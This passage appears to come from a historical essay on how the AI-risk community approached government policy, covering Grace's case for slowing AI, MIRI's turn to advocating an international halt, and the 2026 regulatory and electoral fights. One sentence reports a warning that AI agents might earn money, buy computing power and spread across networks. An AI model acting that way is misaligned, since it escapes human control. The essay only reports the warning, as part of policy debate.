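Placing experts in government took longer because officials tend to hire people with credentials and connections. CSET was the largest attempt. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then headed the research agency of the American intelligence services. CSET studied topics that officials already cared about, such as computer chips and China's technology policy. In testimony to the House science committee, a CSET witness discussed only recent machine learning and warned about systems that are "good enough" to use but have serious flaws.

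In early 2021 Matheny became a White House adviser on technology and national security, and Avril Haines, a co-author of the WestExec report, became director of national intelligence. Open Philanthropy had also paid for scholarships and for career advice from 80,000 Hours, a charity that encouraged its readers to consider jobs in AI policy. By the end of 2021, people who took extreme AI risks seriously had friends in senior government posts. Those officials could recommend decisions from inside government, but they had many other duties, and outsiders could not easily see what they recommended.

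Campaigning was by far the least common activity. Hardly anyone was telling voters that AI might kill them and that they should demand a law, or taking a draft bill from office to office. FLI came closest in August 2021, when it lobbied for a change to the European Commission's proposed AI Act. The Commission planned to regulate AI according to its use, such as in hiring or medical devices. FLI pointed out that a system with many uses might escape the rules, and asked lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems too, which the final Act does.

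### A campaign against killer robots

In London in April 2013, Human Rights Watch and a group of other charities launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They wanted an international treaty and national laws to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Like the people who feared superintelligence, they were worried about a technology that mostly did not exist yet, and they asked governments to act against it.

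A United Nations human rights expert called for a moratorium the next month. In November 2013, the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, agreed to discuss the subject. Their diplomats first met about it in Geneva in May 2014 and set up a formal group of government experts that began work in 2017.

FLI supported a ban on autonomous weapons with its 2015 open letter and with *Slaughterbots*, a short film it made in 2017 with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In the film, swarms of tiny drones hunt down politicians and students. Millions of people watched it online. Allies of the early community could therefore produce frightening, popular propaganda about AI when they wanted a ban.

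The campaign had advantages that opponents of superintelligence lacked. Some of its leaders had won a treaty against landmines in 1997, and one of them, Jody Williams, received a Nobel Peace Prize for that work. Geneva already had a forum for banning weapons. People could picture an armed robot without accepting a theory about how intelligence grows. The quick hearing the campaign got from governments is therefore good evidence that they would discuss a future kind of AI, but weaker evidence that they would have discussed superintelligence in 2013.

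Getting a treaty proved much harder. About 30 countries supported a ban by 2020, but the leading military powers did not. Any member can block a decision under the convention's consensus rule, so a ban there would be a unanimous strategy in Yudkowsky's sense. In December 2021 the members failed to agree even to start negotiations. Campaigners began calling for talks elsewhere, as they had with landmines, so that willing countries could sign a treaty without waiting for the rest.

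## The turn to government from 2022

By 2022, people were openly asking why a community that feared AI did so little to slow it down. Scott Alexander called this the most common question he got when he wrote about AI safety. He answered it in August 2022 in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, his successor to Slate Star Codex.

### Alexander on the careful companies

Alexander asked readers to imagine a world where oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He thought AI safety worked like this. People worried about AI had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI.

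He feared that a campaign against AI companies would do the most damage to those capable of feeling shame, and that less careful companies would then take the lead. Using made-up dates, he described the choice as superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He conceded that a gap of thirty years might give alignment researchers time to succeed. The companies also funded good safety research and gave researchers access to their newest models, and they might stop if the safety community turned on them.

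Alexander worried much less about clumsy regulation. He pointed out that Europe's ban on genetically modified crops and America's restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. One of his ideas was to let only three big companies research AGI, on condition that they went slowly. As a "sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea, but he would accept it if necessary. When he told people who worked on AI policy that a treaty with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than aligning AI, and he conceded.

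His argument therefore relied little on the old distrust of regulators. He held back mainly because he hoped that a careful group would keep its lead and study safety at its own pace, which was closer to the small-team expectation.

### Grace's double standard

In December, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Katja Grace made a general complaint out of the point Alexander had conceded, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). In her account, people around her had spent a decade and a half trying to design "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness" and had found it very hard. When somebody suggested trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they objected that this would mean coordinating many people. Grace thought they were less ambitious about coordination than about technical work. She wrote that if they had been as defeatist about technical work, Yudkowsky would have noticed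 the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

She had spent months collecting reasons for inaction. Some people told her a delay would only postpone everyone's death by a few years, or that nobody could convince enough people when even AI professors were unmoved. Others thought fast progress now would be smoother and therefore safer, or that safety research works best just before dangerous AI arrives. Some expected ignorant regulators to write the wrong rules.

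Grace also suspected motives that people were less ready to defend. If advanced AI would greatly extend lives, some might fear that a delay would mean dying just before it came. Some people found it painful to look like Luddites or to obstruct a friend's project. Many also seemed to treat any nonzero force as unlimited, so they considered a regulation worthless unless it stopped every dangerous project. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2001, when he wrote that a policy against AI fails as soon as anyone builds one.

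She answered the worry about ignorant regulators under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment". She argued that people have to understand a particular thing to speed it up, but rules made in ignorance slow down whole industries every day, usually by accident. This was a strong reply to the 2001 case against regulation. Yudkowsky had wanted a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI, which inspectors could not enforce without understanding his theory. Officials who only have to slow AI down need to know much less, so someone could have a very low opinion of regulators and still want them to regulate AI.

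### Technologies that people held back

Grace also disputed the idea that restraint would be radical. She listed technologies that she guessed were valuable but had advanced far more slowly than they could have, because of concerns about safety or ethics. They included:

- Vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.
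- Nuclear energy, fracking and geoengineering.
- Genetic engineering. Early researchers on recombinant DNA agreed to a moratorium and then to guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.
- Human cloning and the genetic modification of people. Countries with very different cultures have avoided both without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes.
- Nuclear and biological weapons.

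Grace added that progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. She concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

The list is good evidence that societies can delay a useful technology for decades, but weaker evidence that they can delay one that large companies badly want and already sell. A reader of this debate argued that, of Alexander's examples, governments could easily restrict genetically modified crops because the crops were new, whereas fossil fuels had already spread through the whole economy. On that view, AI was easier to restrain in 2022 than it would be later.

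### When a race is worth running

Grace used a small game to examine the fear of losing a race. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs each player ten units. On average, a player gets:

| | The rival builds | The rival does not build |
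|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Do not build** | −10 | 0 |

A player should copy whatever the rival does. If both can see that the other will hold back, neither has a reason to start.

The result depends on the chance of catastrophe, *p*. A player who builds alone can expect

−1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 9 − 20*p*,

which beats holding back only if *p* is below 45%. If the rival is already building, joining in is better as long as *p* is below 90%. Below 45%, then, the game is an ordinary arms race, and above 90% nobody should build whatever the other player does.

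Grace reported that the median AI researcher gave a 5–10% chance of extinction, which is well within the range that produces an arms race in her game. But she said she had made up the game's numbers, and they make extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction instead costs 100 units, building alone is worth 9 − 110*p*, where *p* is the probability of extinction, and the arms race ends when *p* reaches about 8%. Two governments that agree on the danger could therefore still disagree about racing if one thinks defeat is nearly as bad as extinction.

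She also built a more complicated model, in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one case, the rival put all its effort into speed, and half of any safety work also helped the other side. The best choice was still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because this brought the rival halfway to full safety. She claimed only that the models were better than the intuition that one has to race, not that they were very good.

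### Objections to slowing down

Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quoted, thought regulation would fail because voters, politicians and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected that trying to regulate would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace accepted that companies might retaliate, but she objected to calling a push for caution a betrayal. About half the researchers in the survey were more pessimistic than she was, and most of them presumably didn't want to destroy the world.

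Other readers worried about an "overhang", in which chips and methods could keep improving while developers are not allowed to train larger models, so that AI advances suddenly when the limit ends. This is a serious problem for a short pause that covers only training, but less so for a policy that also restricts chips and research.

Yudkowsky objected that a delay would be short. He had written that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replied that even in one extra year, some of the world's eight billion people might do something useful, and that opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020. She also doubted that the public was as hard to convince as her friends assumed. She had explained AI risk to taxi drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist, who responded with a rant about the dangers of AI. This is slight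 evidence, but the response to Yudkowsky's own appeal a few months later also suggested that the public was easier to convince than her friends thought.

### The article in TIME

In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold and lower the limit on training as methods improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

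In 2008 he had classed halting a technology as a unanimous strategy, which one defector can defeat. The airstrike was his answer to that problem. He wrote in a note that the plan would not work if every country had to join voluntarily, but that a group of powerful allies could enforce it against the rest. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. Some readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional weapons, used even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation.

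Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the proposal in his article. He wrote that he had spent twenty years looking for alternatives because he doubted that this last resort was available.

Still, he had felt "a tiny flash of hope" when friends told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the danger, tended to say that maybe nobody should build such an AI. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. In 2001 he had bet that the brightest researchers would look after safety and that politicians would handle it badly. By 2023 he had lost faith in the researchers and was pleasantly surprised by everyone else.

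### Why MIRI changed its strategy

MIRI made the same turn as an organisation in 2023. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI would now put policy and public communication ahead of research, and would aim for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. He wrote that "our hope in anyone finding technical solutions in time has declined", and that the moderate success of MIRI's public outreach had made it more hopeful about governments. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, more cautiously called MIRI "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about agreements between governments.

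Despair alone does not seem to have turned MIRI toward government. Nate Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", but MIRI then spent two years looking for better plans and explaining its views to other researchers instead of turning to governments. In April 2022 Yudkowsky recommended an attitude he called "dying with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarizes this as improving humanity's odds of survival as much as possible without expecting to win.

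The reception changed in 2023. Yudkowsky's article was the most-viewed page on TIME's website for a week, and a reporter asked about it at a White House briefing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, spoke publicly about extinction. In December, Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

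MIRI's turn to government depended both on its loss of hope in research and on its discovery that officials in Washington would listen. Someone answering for MIRI in the comments wrote that without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time, they would "indeed be much less gung-ho about government intervention".

MIRI still doubted that governments were competent, even if they were willing to listen. Bourgon noted that regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to let AI advance again. One attraction of the alternative Soares favoured, enhancing human intelligence first and leaving AI until later, was that officials could more easily judge whether it had succeeded. Bourgon thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but chose it because every other plan looked worse. If governments would not agree to a halt, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch",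 meaning the legal and technical means to stop AI development later.

Not everyone agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, thought MIRI's strength was technical work and expected persuading AI companies to achieve more than laws would over the next one to three years. One commenter estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and thought this was too few to conclude that the problem was hopeless. Another, who had argued with MIRI about strategy since 2011, thought it had once been overconfident that it could solve the problem quickly and was now probably overconfident about the difficulty. They put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50% and thought this was more than enough to justify a pause. If so, MIRI could have reached the same policy while being much less pessimistic about alignment.

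### The 2025 book and the proposed agreement

MIRI said its new aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued for this publicly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. Soares also gave interviews that month, including Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in which he called on the United States, China and other countries to work together to stop superintelligence.

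The book's online supplement shows most clearly what the two men still thought about regulators. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they wrote that humanity regulates technology far too much in many cases. They thought America's drug regulator killed far more people by delaying medicines than it saved, and that onerous rules had essentially destroyed the country's nuclear power industry. They were also baffled that every state makes hair stylists pass an exam. A libertarian could have made the same complaints in 2001, but they now used them as grounds for hope, since governments that can obstruct medicine and housing can presumably obstruct superintelligence.

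They even worried that officials would regulate AI too little. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), another part of the supplement, warns that governments might treat AI as "a normal technology that should not be strangled by overregulation".

In 2003 Yudkowsky challenged advocates of regulation to describe one rule in enough detail to enforce it. For a long time few people could do this for a ban on AGI. *What could a policy banning AGI look like* reports that a LessWrong member put that question to between five and ten people, some of whom knew about policy. None had thought about it, apparently because such a ban had no political support.

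In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's researchers proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research toward superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Member countries could keep using existing AI under supervision, while others would lose access to advanced chips and technical help. The researchers thought the plan would work if governments adopted it at once, though better methods might weaken it, and they acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

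Much of this resembles the enforcement half of Hibbard's 2003 draft, which included licensed computing centres and controls on chips. MIRI left out the other half, which Yudkowsky had objected to, because a ban does not require officials to choose an AI's goals. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the book's own version of a treaty, is also as modest as Hibbard had been, and includes the statement "We are not policymakers".

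The plan depends on the danger being as great as the book claims. A reviewer for Lawfare, a website about law and national security, thought the book had not proved this. MIRI's report also makes a weaker argument, about how governments should respond even if the chance of extinction is only 10%. At that level a ban lasting decades is harder to justify, because the benefits it would postpone look much more likely.

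### What Yudkowsky had changed his mind about

In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argued that violence against AI companies would be wrong and also useless, because only a rule that applied everywhere could stop superintelligence.

The essay includes his most direct statement about trust, that politicians were "a lot more sensible, in some real-life cases" than he had expected from the libertarian writing he read decades earlier. His example was a proposed American ban on new data centres. He had told its supporters that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad, and they later added a rule against exporting data-centre chips to countries without similar laws. He believed his advice had plausibly made a difference. He came to trust politicians somewhat more,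 though this is one example and he limited the compliment to "some" cases.

His view of how AI progresses had changed much more. In 2008 he had thought a few insights might put one project far ahead. Now he wrote that no single researcher held the secret, and that if the person about to find the next piece died, somebody else would find a different piece a few months later. This view is close to what Hanson had argued against him, and it removes much of the reason for backing a small team, because a good team cannot count on a long lead.

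He remained impatient with partial measures. He wrote that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, and that everyone would still die, only slightly later. Grace answered that "later" may be worth a lot. A small national law can also help produce a larger one, as the rule on chip exports suggests.

He also answered people who said a ban would require a global tyranny. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people said the same about nuclear weapons, yet governments greatly slowed their spread without making everyone obey an international agency every day. He thought an order not to smuggle chips and build a superintelligence would hardly affect ordinary people.

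### Demands and opposition in 2026

By late 2026, a halt was only the most drastic of several proposals.

| Proposal | What would happen | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (September) | AI companies make voluntary safety commitments. Six of them later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. | The companies |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | The government helps to build tools for slowing AI down, in case this becomes necessary. | The United States government |
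| Dario Amodei's plan (November) | Developers face mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. The government can block risky training, and a much stronger model has to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it helps to build the next one. | Congress |
| MIRI's agreement | Countries stop work toward superintelligence and supervise advanced chips. | The United States, China and their allies |

Employees of the AI companies wrote "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 of them signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories did not yet ask for a slowdown. On LessWrong, *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argued for slower progress over a complete stop, a position between theirs and MIRI's. Amodei also opposed a general pause.

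David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets its regulators to serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, since in 2022 Alexander had openly considered a "company-approved regulatory capture" route, in which the government would protect a few big companies from competition and they would go slowly in return. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, had warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if rules keep powerful models inside a few companies, those companies will know more and be able to do more than anyone else, including the governments that regulate them. But a wait of 60 to 90 days would mostly hold back the leading developers, including Anthropic, so it would be a poor way to crush smaller rivals.

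The administration's main objection was China. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Grace had answered this objection in 2022, writing that if China was all that kept America from restraining itself, then China could propose a mutual slowdown and America would go along, so somebody should be talking to China. Bessent's argument depends on nobody being able to get China to agree, which is a reason to find out whether anyone can.

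By 2026, the amount of money invested in AI had made it harder for a government to slow AI down than it was in 2022. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth was in those shares. A slowdown might therefore have caused a crash, whereas in 2022 it would have disappointed some investors.

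### Elections and donations

The industry also entered politics. In 2025, Silicon Valley executives and investors put more than $100 million into a political network that opposes AI regulation, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter. The network's main fundraising group, Leading the Future, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York state legislator, had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. By late April 2026, the group had spent about $2.5 million on advertisements against him.

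People worried about AI risk responded by campaigning for Alex Bores. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the EA Forum, argued that the industry wanted to make an example of him to scare other politicians. Such posts asked readers to give money to a named candidate in a party primary. In 2012, by contrast, LessWrong members had argued over whether the site should join a protest against an internet bill.

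They were badly outspent. A reader of Transformer compared $880,000 in direct donations with the $25 million that super PACs, which can spend without limit, had put into races involving AI. To make up the difference, each dollar given directly would have to achieve about 28 times as much as a super PAC dollar. According to another comment, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, 10,000 times what an Anthropic employee could give to that company's political committee.

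Leicht, in *The Flood*, criticised the safety movement for relying too heavily on one electoral bet. He blamed a lack of breadth more than bad judgement. When Anthropic and its employees wanted to spend money on politics, they found only a few established groups run by credible political operatives. If he is right, the movement was suffering from its late start, because experienced campaigners take years to train.

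The old aversion to politics also persisted. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, complained that many LessWrong members had upvoted his call for a global law but thought electoral politics was pointless or harmful. It asked how they expected to get the law. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argued that an extra hour of advocacy did more good than an extra hour of research, and noted that in 2023 the AI industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission as civil society did. In *Best practices already exist*, a writer on the Alignment Forum largely blamed "learned helplessness around politics" for technical people's reluctance to switch to advocacy, but had seen more and more of them join advocacy groups and do well there. One person who had followed rationalism for about a decade founded a political organisation,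 Sapiens First, and explained why in *A political movement will save us from extinction*.

### Those who still oppose state control

Some people who take AI seriously still fear governments more. Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who both write about AI risk, thought a long ban would eventually need a global police state, because research could move to countries with weaker laws and better methods might one day let people build AGI on a personal computer. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replied that restrictions on other technologies had not led to anything like this. That is true, but nobody has had to police a dangerous technology that runs on an ordinary laptop. The police-state objection is much stronger against a ban meant to last fifty years than against one meant to last five.

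Others doubted that a slowdown would help even if the government were not oppressive. A commenter on *We can prevent progress* was confident that the American government could bury AI developers in paperwork, but had "no faith whatsoever" that it would spare safety research. This is the weak point of Grace's argument that obstruction doesn't require good judgment. Officials can slow AI down without understanding it, but they may need to understand it quite well to slow only the dangerous part. The same commenter compared Anthropic's recent conduct with the government's and saw no reason to give the government more control.

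The libertarian blog Technology Liberation Front called global controls unwise and pauses "largely futile", since many nations would not agree to them. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Soares appealed to the libertarian principle that a person's freedom ends where it harms others. He argued that AI companies should therefore have to buy insurance against destroying the world, at a price that would make recklessness unaffordable. He did not expect any government to set up such a scheme, but his argument shows that a person can want AI companies stopped without giving up libertarian principles.

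Alexander had accepted some controls. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* he guessed that one proposed set of rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, while the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. At that rate, falling costs would offset a 5% increase in about seven weeks. This addresses the complaint about cost, but it does less to reassure people who worry about what a government might do with a list of every advanced chip and its owner.

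Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, moved partway toward supporting government action. He had written in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* that he opposed "literally almost all AI regulation". By September 2026 he was warning that AI agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Axios quoted him saying that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

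### Small teams inside large companies

MIRI gave up the expectation that a few careful people would decide the outcome, but Alexander's history suggests that the AI companies had taken it up. He speculated that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one place, under leaders who cared about safety, so that nobody would have to race. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had talked of pausing near superintelligence so that the world's best minds could check the work. OpenAI's 2018 charter states that the company must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", and promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first.

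This is still a local strategy, although it involves thousands of employees. It relies on the right people building superhuman AI first, and it has the weakness that Grace pointed out. If such AIs will pursue goals of their own, the good intentions of the people who switch them on matter very little. Yet Grace also guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, so she too thought a few people might matter a great deal.

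By 2026, Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote that if Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire and replace him, and that if the whole company gave up, its researchers would go elsewhere. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" apparently had a similar worry. They kept their jobs at frontier AI companies, but they no longer trusted those companies to slow down without the government's help. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI to build AI more safely.

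## Whether the attitudes delayed policy advocacy

In mid-2023, when AI was suddenly all over the news, a member called Ras1513, who had read LessWrong for at least ten years, published a first post there titled *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023). Ras1513 asked why the community had no media training, no material that ordinary people could follow, no advocates with contacts in politics, and no "battle plans in the basement of the pentagon". Ras1513 argued that twenty years would have been long enough to train a generation of people and place them in key policy jobs. The model was the Federalist Society, a group of conservative American lawyers that began small and became very influential.

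One possible answer is that the community's attitudes to politics were to blame. That answer combines four claims:

1. The people who set the community's agenda and controlled its money held the attitudes.
2. The attitudes, rather than something else, kept people out of advocacy.
3. Without the attitudes, advocacy would have begun earlier.
4. Earlier advocacy would have done good.

The first three make up the charge that these attitudes delayed policy advocacy. The fourth is separate, because if early advocacy would have done harm, the delay was a good thing.

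Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008, and the transcript of his 2013 conversation with Karnofsky and Amodei, are much better evidence than the rest because they record what people thought before anyone was looking for someone to blame. The replies to Ras1513 are memories, and many of their writers were defending or regretting their own choices. Most of the essays from 2025 and 2026 are by people who want to persuade readers to fund something or to stop funding it.

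### Who held the attitudes

The documents leave little doubt that these attitudes delayed policy advocacy at the Singularity Institute, later MIRI. Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to set the institute's direction, published his distrust of regulation in 2001 and his preference for local strategies in 2008. He also coined the slogan against political argument.

The attitudes of the people with the most money are harder to classify. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, the largest funder from 2015, and had told Yudkowsky two years earlier that a small team was the wrong plan and that powerful people would listen. Muehlhauser, who had joined Open Philanthropy from MIRI, doubted elites, but the reason he gave in 2020 for avoiding most policy goals was that he couldn't tell which ones would help, which is a doubt about his own knowledge as much as about governments. Open Philanthropy also expected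 the AI it worried about to arrive "in the coming decades", so it seemed to have time to learn which goals would help.

LessWrong had less influence on AI policy work than some of its readers supposed. Replying to Ras1513, a former employee of the Future of Humanity Institute guessed that in 2019 most people on the site would have thought it useless for Toby Ord, one of the institute's philosophers, to engage with the United Nations. Ord did so anyway. Another respondent, who had spent 18 months in Washington, knew between 10 and 20 people there who worked on AI policy and had met perhaps 100 more. Most of them had started before 2022, in ordinary jobs at think tanks and in government, and only a few spent much time on LessWrong. Ras1513 was encouraged to learn that not everything had centred on the site.

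The Singularity Institute and MIRI therefore held these attitudes, at least until about 2015, but the people who funded most of the work after that held them only weakly.

### Other reasons for staying away

Many things besides the attitudes could have kept people out of advocacy, and they apply to different years.

| Possible reason | Years it could explain | Separate from the attitudes? |
|---|---|---|
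| There were too few people and too little money. | 2000 to about 2015 | Yes |
| Powerful AI seemed decades away. | 2000 to about 2020 | Yes |
| Officials were not interested. | 2000 to 2022 | Yes |
| Nobody had a concrete request. | 2000 to about 2023 | Partly, because people who distrust regulation rarely draft any |
| Warning governments might start a race between them. | From 2012 at the latest | Mostly |
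| Funders were cautious. | From 2015 | Mostly |
| People worried about AI were friends and colleagues of the people building it. | From 2015 | Partly, because many hoped that a careful company would win |

The respondent from the Future of Humanity Institute blamed a shortage of people. Around 2019, staff there noticed growing hostility between researchers on AI ethics, who mostly study present harms, and researchers on AI safety. The respondent expected the quarrel to get much worse once AI risk became a mainstream subject, and proposed that each side attend the other's conferences and write papers in the other's language, but no one had time to do this. The institute had dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's time. A project to test ways of explaining existential risk to the public failed for the same reason.

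A second respondent went through the field person by person, asking whether Jason Matheny could have done better than help write the American government's 2016 strategic plan for AI and then found CSET, and whether the journalist Kelsey Piper could have done better than write for Vox from 2018. Probably neither could have, but Ras1513 had not suggested taking anyone away from good work. It remains unclear why nobody hired other people. Lack of money is enough to explain this before 2015, but not afterward, since Open Philanthropy could find $55 million for CSET.

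Long timelines explain less of the delay in policy advocacy than they seem to. One respondent wrote that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had surprised most people, and that the consensus before it had been for longer timelines. Another commenter admitted to having mostly ignored that type of model until then. But Yudkowsky had written that political movements take decades, so someone who expected dangerous AI in 2040 had a good reason to start a movement in 2010. A distant date better explains why officials would not have listened.

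Other respondents instead remembered expecting somebody to build the first powerful AI in a basement, with so little warning that the public and the government would have almost no role. Ras1513 found this persuasive and agreed that public policy made little sense if "basement guy" was the main actor. Their memory of this small-team expectation supports the charge of delay. It is also the best-supported memory in the thread, because Yudkowsky had published much the same reasoning in 2008. One respondent thought that belief in a hard takeoff had been a factor but not the central one, and that in recent years it was no longer clearly the majority view.

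It is hard to know how interested officials would have been, since so few people approached them. The White House's 2016 report gave superintelligence little weight. Yet Sherman had asked about it in Congress in 2003, and diplomats agreed to discuss killer robots within a year of the campaign's launch. A respondent pointed out that the average person had always cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI risk, with no sign that this was about to change. That is a good reason to expect that advocates would have found only a small audience in 2015, but reaching it could still have been worthwhile.

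The community's lack of a concrete policy request is well documented. In 2013, LessWrong members were asking what to lobby for, and ten years later a respondent to Ras1513 wrote that nobody could communicate a plan because nobody had one. Another respondent thought that any plan would have become outdated every couple of years. A safety researcher at an AI company had assumed that the community's requests would grow gradually as more people became convinced. The researcher would have wanted some "huge asks" ready in advance if they had foreseen how suddenly opinion would change.

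But distrust of regulation would also produce a shortage of proposals, because people who expect any rule to be unworkable have little reason to draft one. Hibbard, who did not share this distrust, wrote a draft in three days after someone challenged him to. Ignorance about good policy was a real obstacle, and these attitudes probably made it last longer.

Fear of a race between states is a more independent explanation, and it also appears in a document from the time, Muehlhauser's 2012 exchange with Hibbard. People who fear such a race must think governments are unwise but fairly good at building things, which differs from believing that officials are clumsy. Some people extended the fear to the public, and for them silence was a deliberate strategy. One respondent in 2023 called every new recruit a liability and said it would be a "nightmare scenario" if 30 million Americans noticed how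 important AI was.

### Friends in the AI companies

Alignment researchers also kept silent out of fear, according to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, described an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" among them, and a habit of giving the leaders of AI companies the benefit of the doubt. He found very few public discussions from before ChatGPT about whether the community should criticise those companies. When he reread one, he was horrified to discover that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

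Ngo's recollection is better evidence than most of the others because it reflects badly on him and the vote was still on record. However, he reconstructed his reasons for the vote afterwards. He also searched for public criticism of OpenAI by Paul Christiano from the years when Christiano was the company's most influential alignment researcher. He found only an endorsement of its safety team. Ngo acknowledged that it is very normal not to criticise one's employer in public, but he expected more from a leader of a movement.

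Friendship cannot explain the years before 2015, when there were few such employers to offend. This explanation is also partly a form of the small-team expectation. The safety researcher who wished for "huge asks" had joined an AI company mainly to advise people making important decisions, and thought the plan had gone fairly well, although outsiders would not see much evidence of it. People with such plans risked losing their influence if they campaigned for laws that their colleagues opposed.

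Ngo wanted people to hold each other to account in honest public conversations. A reply, *Pragmatisation the way forward*, called the field politically naive and recommended working with money and power instead. Both authors wanted to change how people behave now, which may have influenced how they described the past.

### What the norm against politics did

The best evidence that the norm itself discouraged advocates comes from a competition for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk that the Center for AI Safety ran in 2022. One of the organisers remembered that it was very controversial on LessWrong because it seemed too political, although nobody had planned to use the entries for political outreach. The organiser thought such norms were fair for research but had a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to do advocacy. The controversy was public, so anyone can check this recollection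 against the comments.

Another respondent wrote that people at MIRI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills, had more or less actively resisted any marketing push to persuade a mass audience. According to this respondent, they feared that a mass movement would fill up with people who could not hold the kind of discussion LessWrong was for. The original reason for keeping politics off LessWrong was similar, but people were now applying it to what others did elsewhere.

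Still, the competition took place, and its winners received their prizes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had expected a surge of interest and spent much of 2022 on outreach instead of technical work. The norm made advocacy less pleasant for people who cared what LessWrong thought of them, but it could not stop anyone who had funding.

### Three researchers for every advocate

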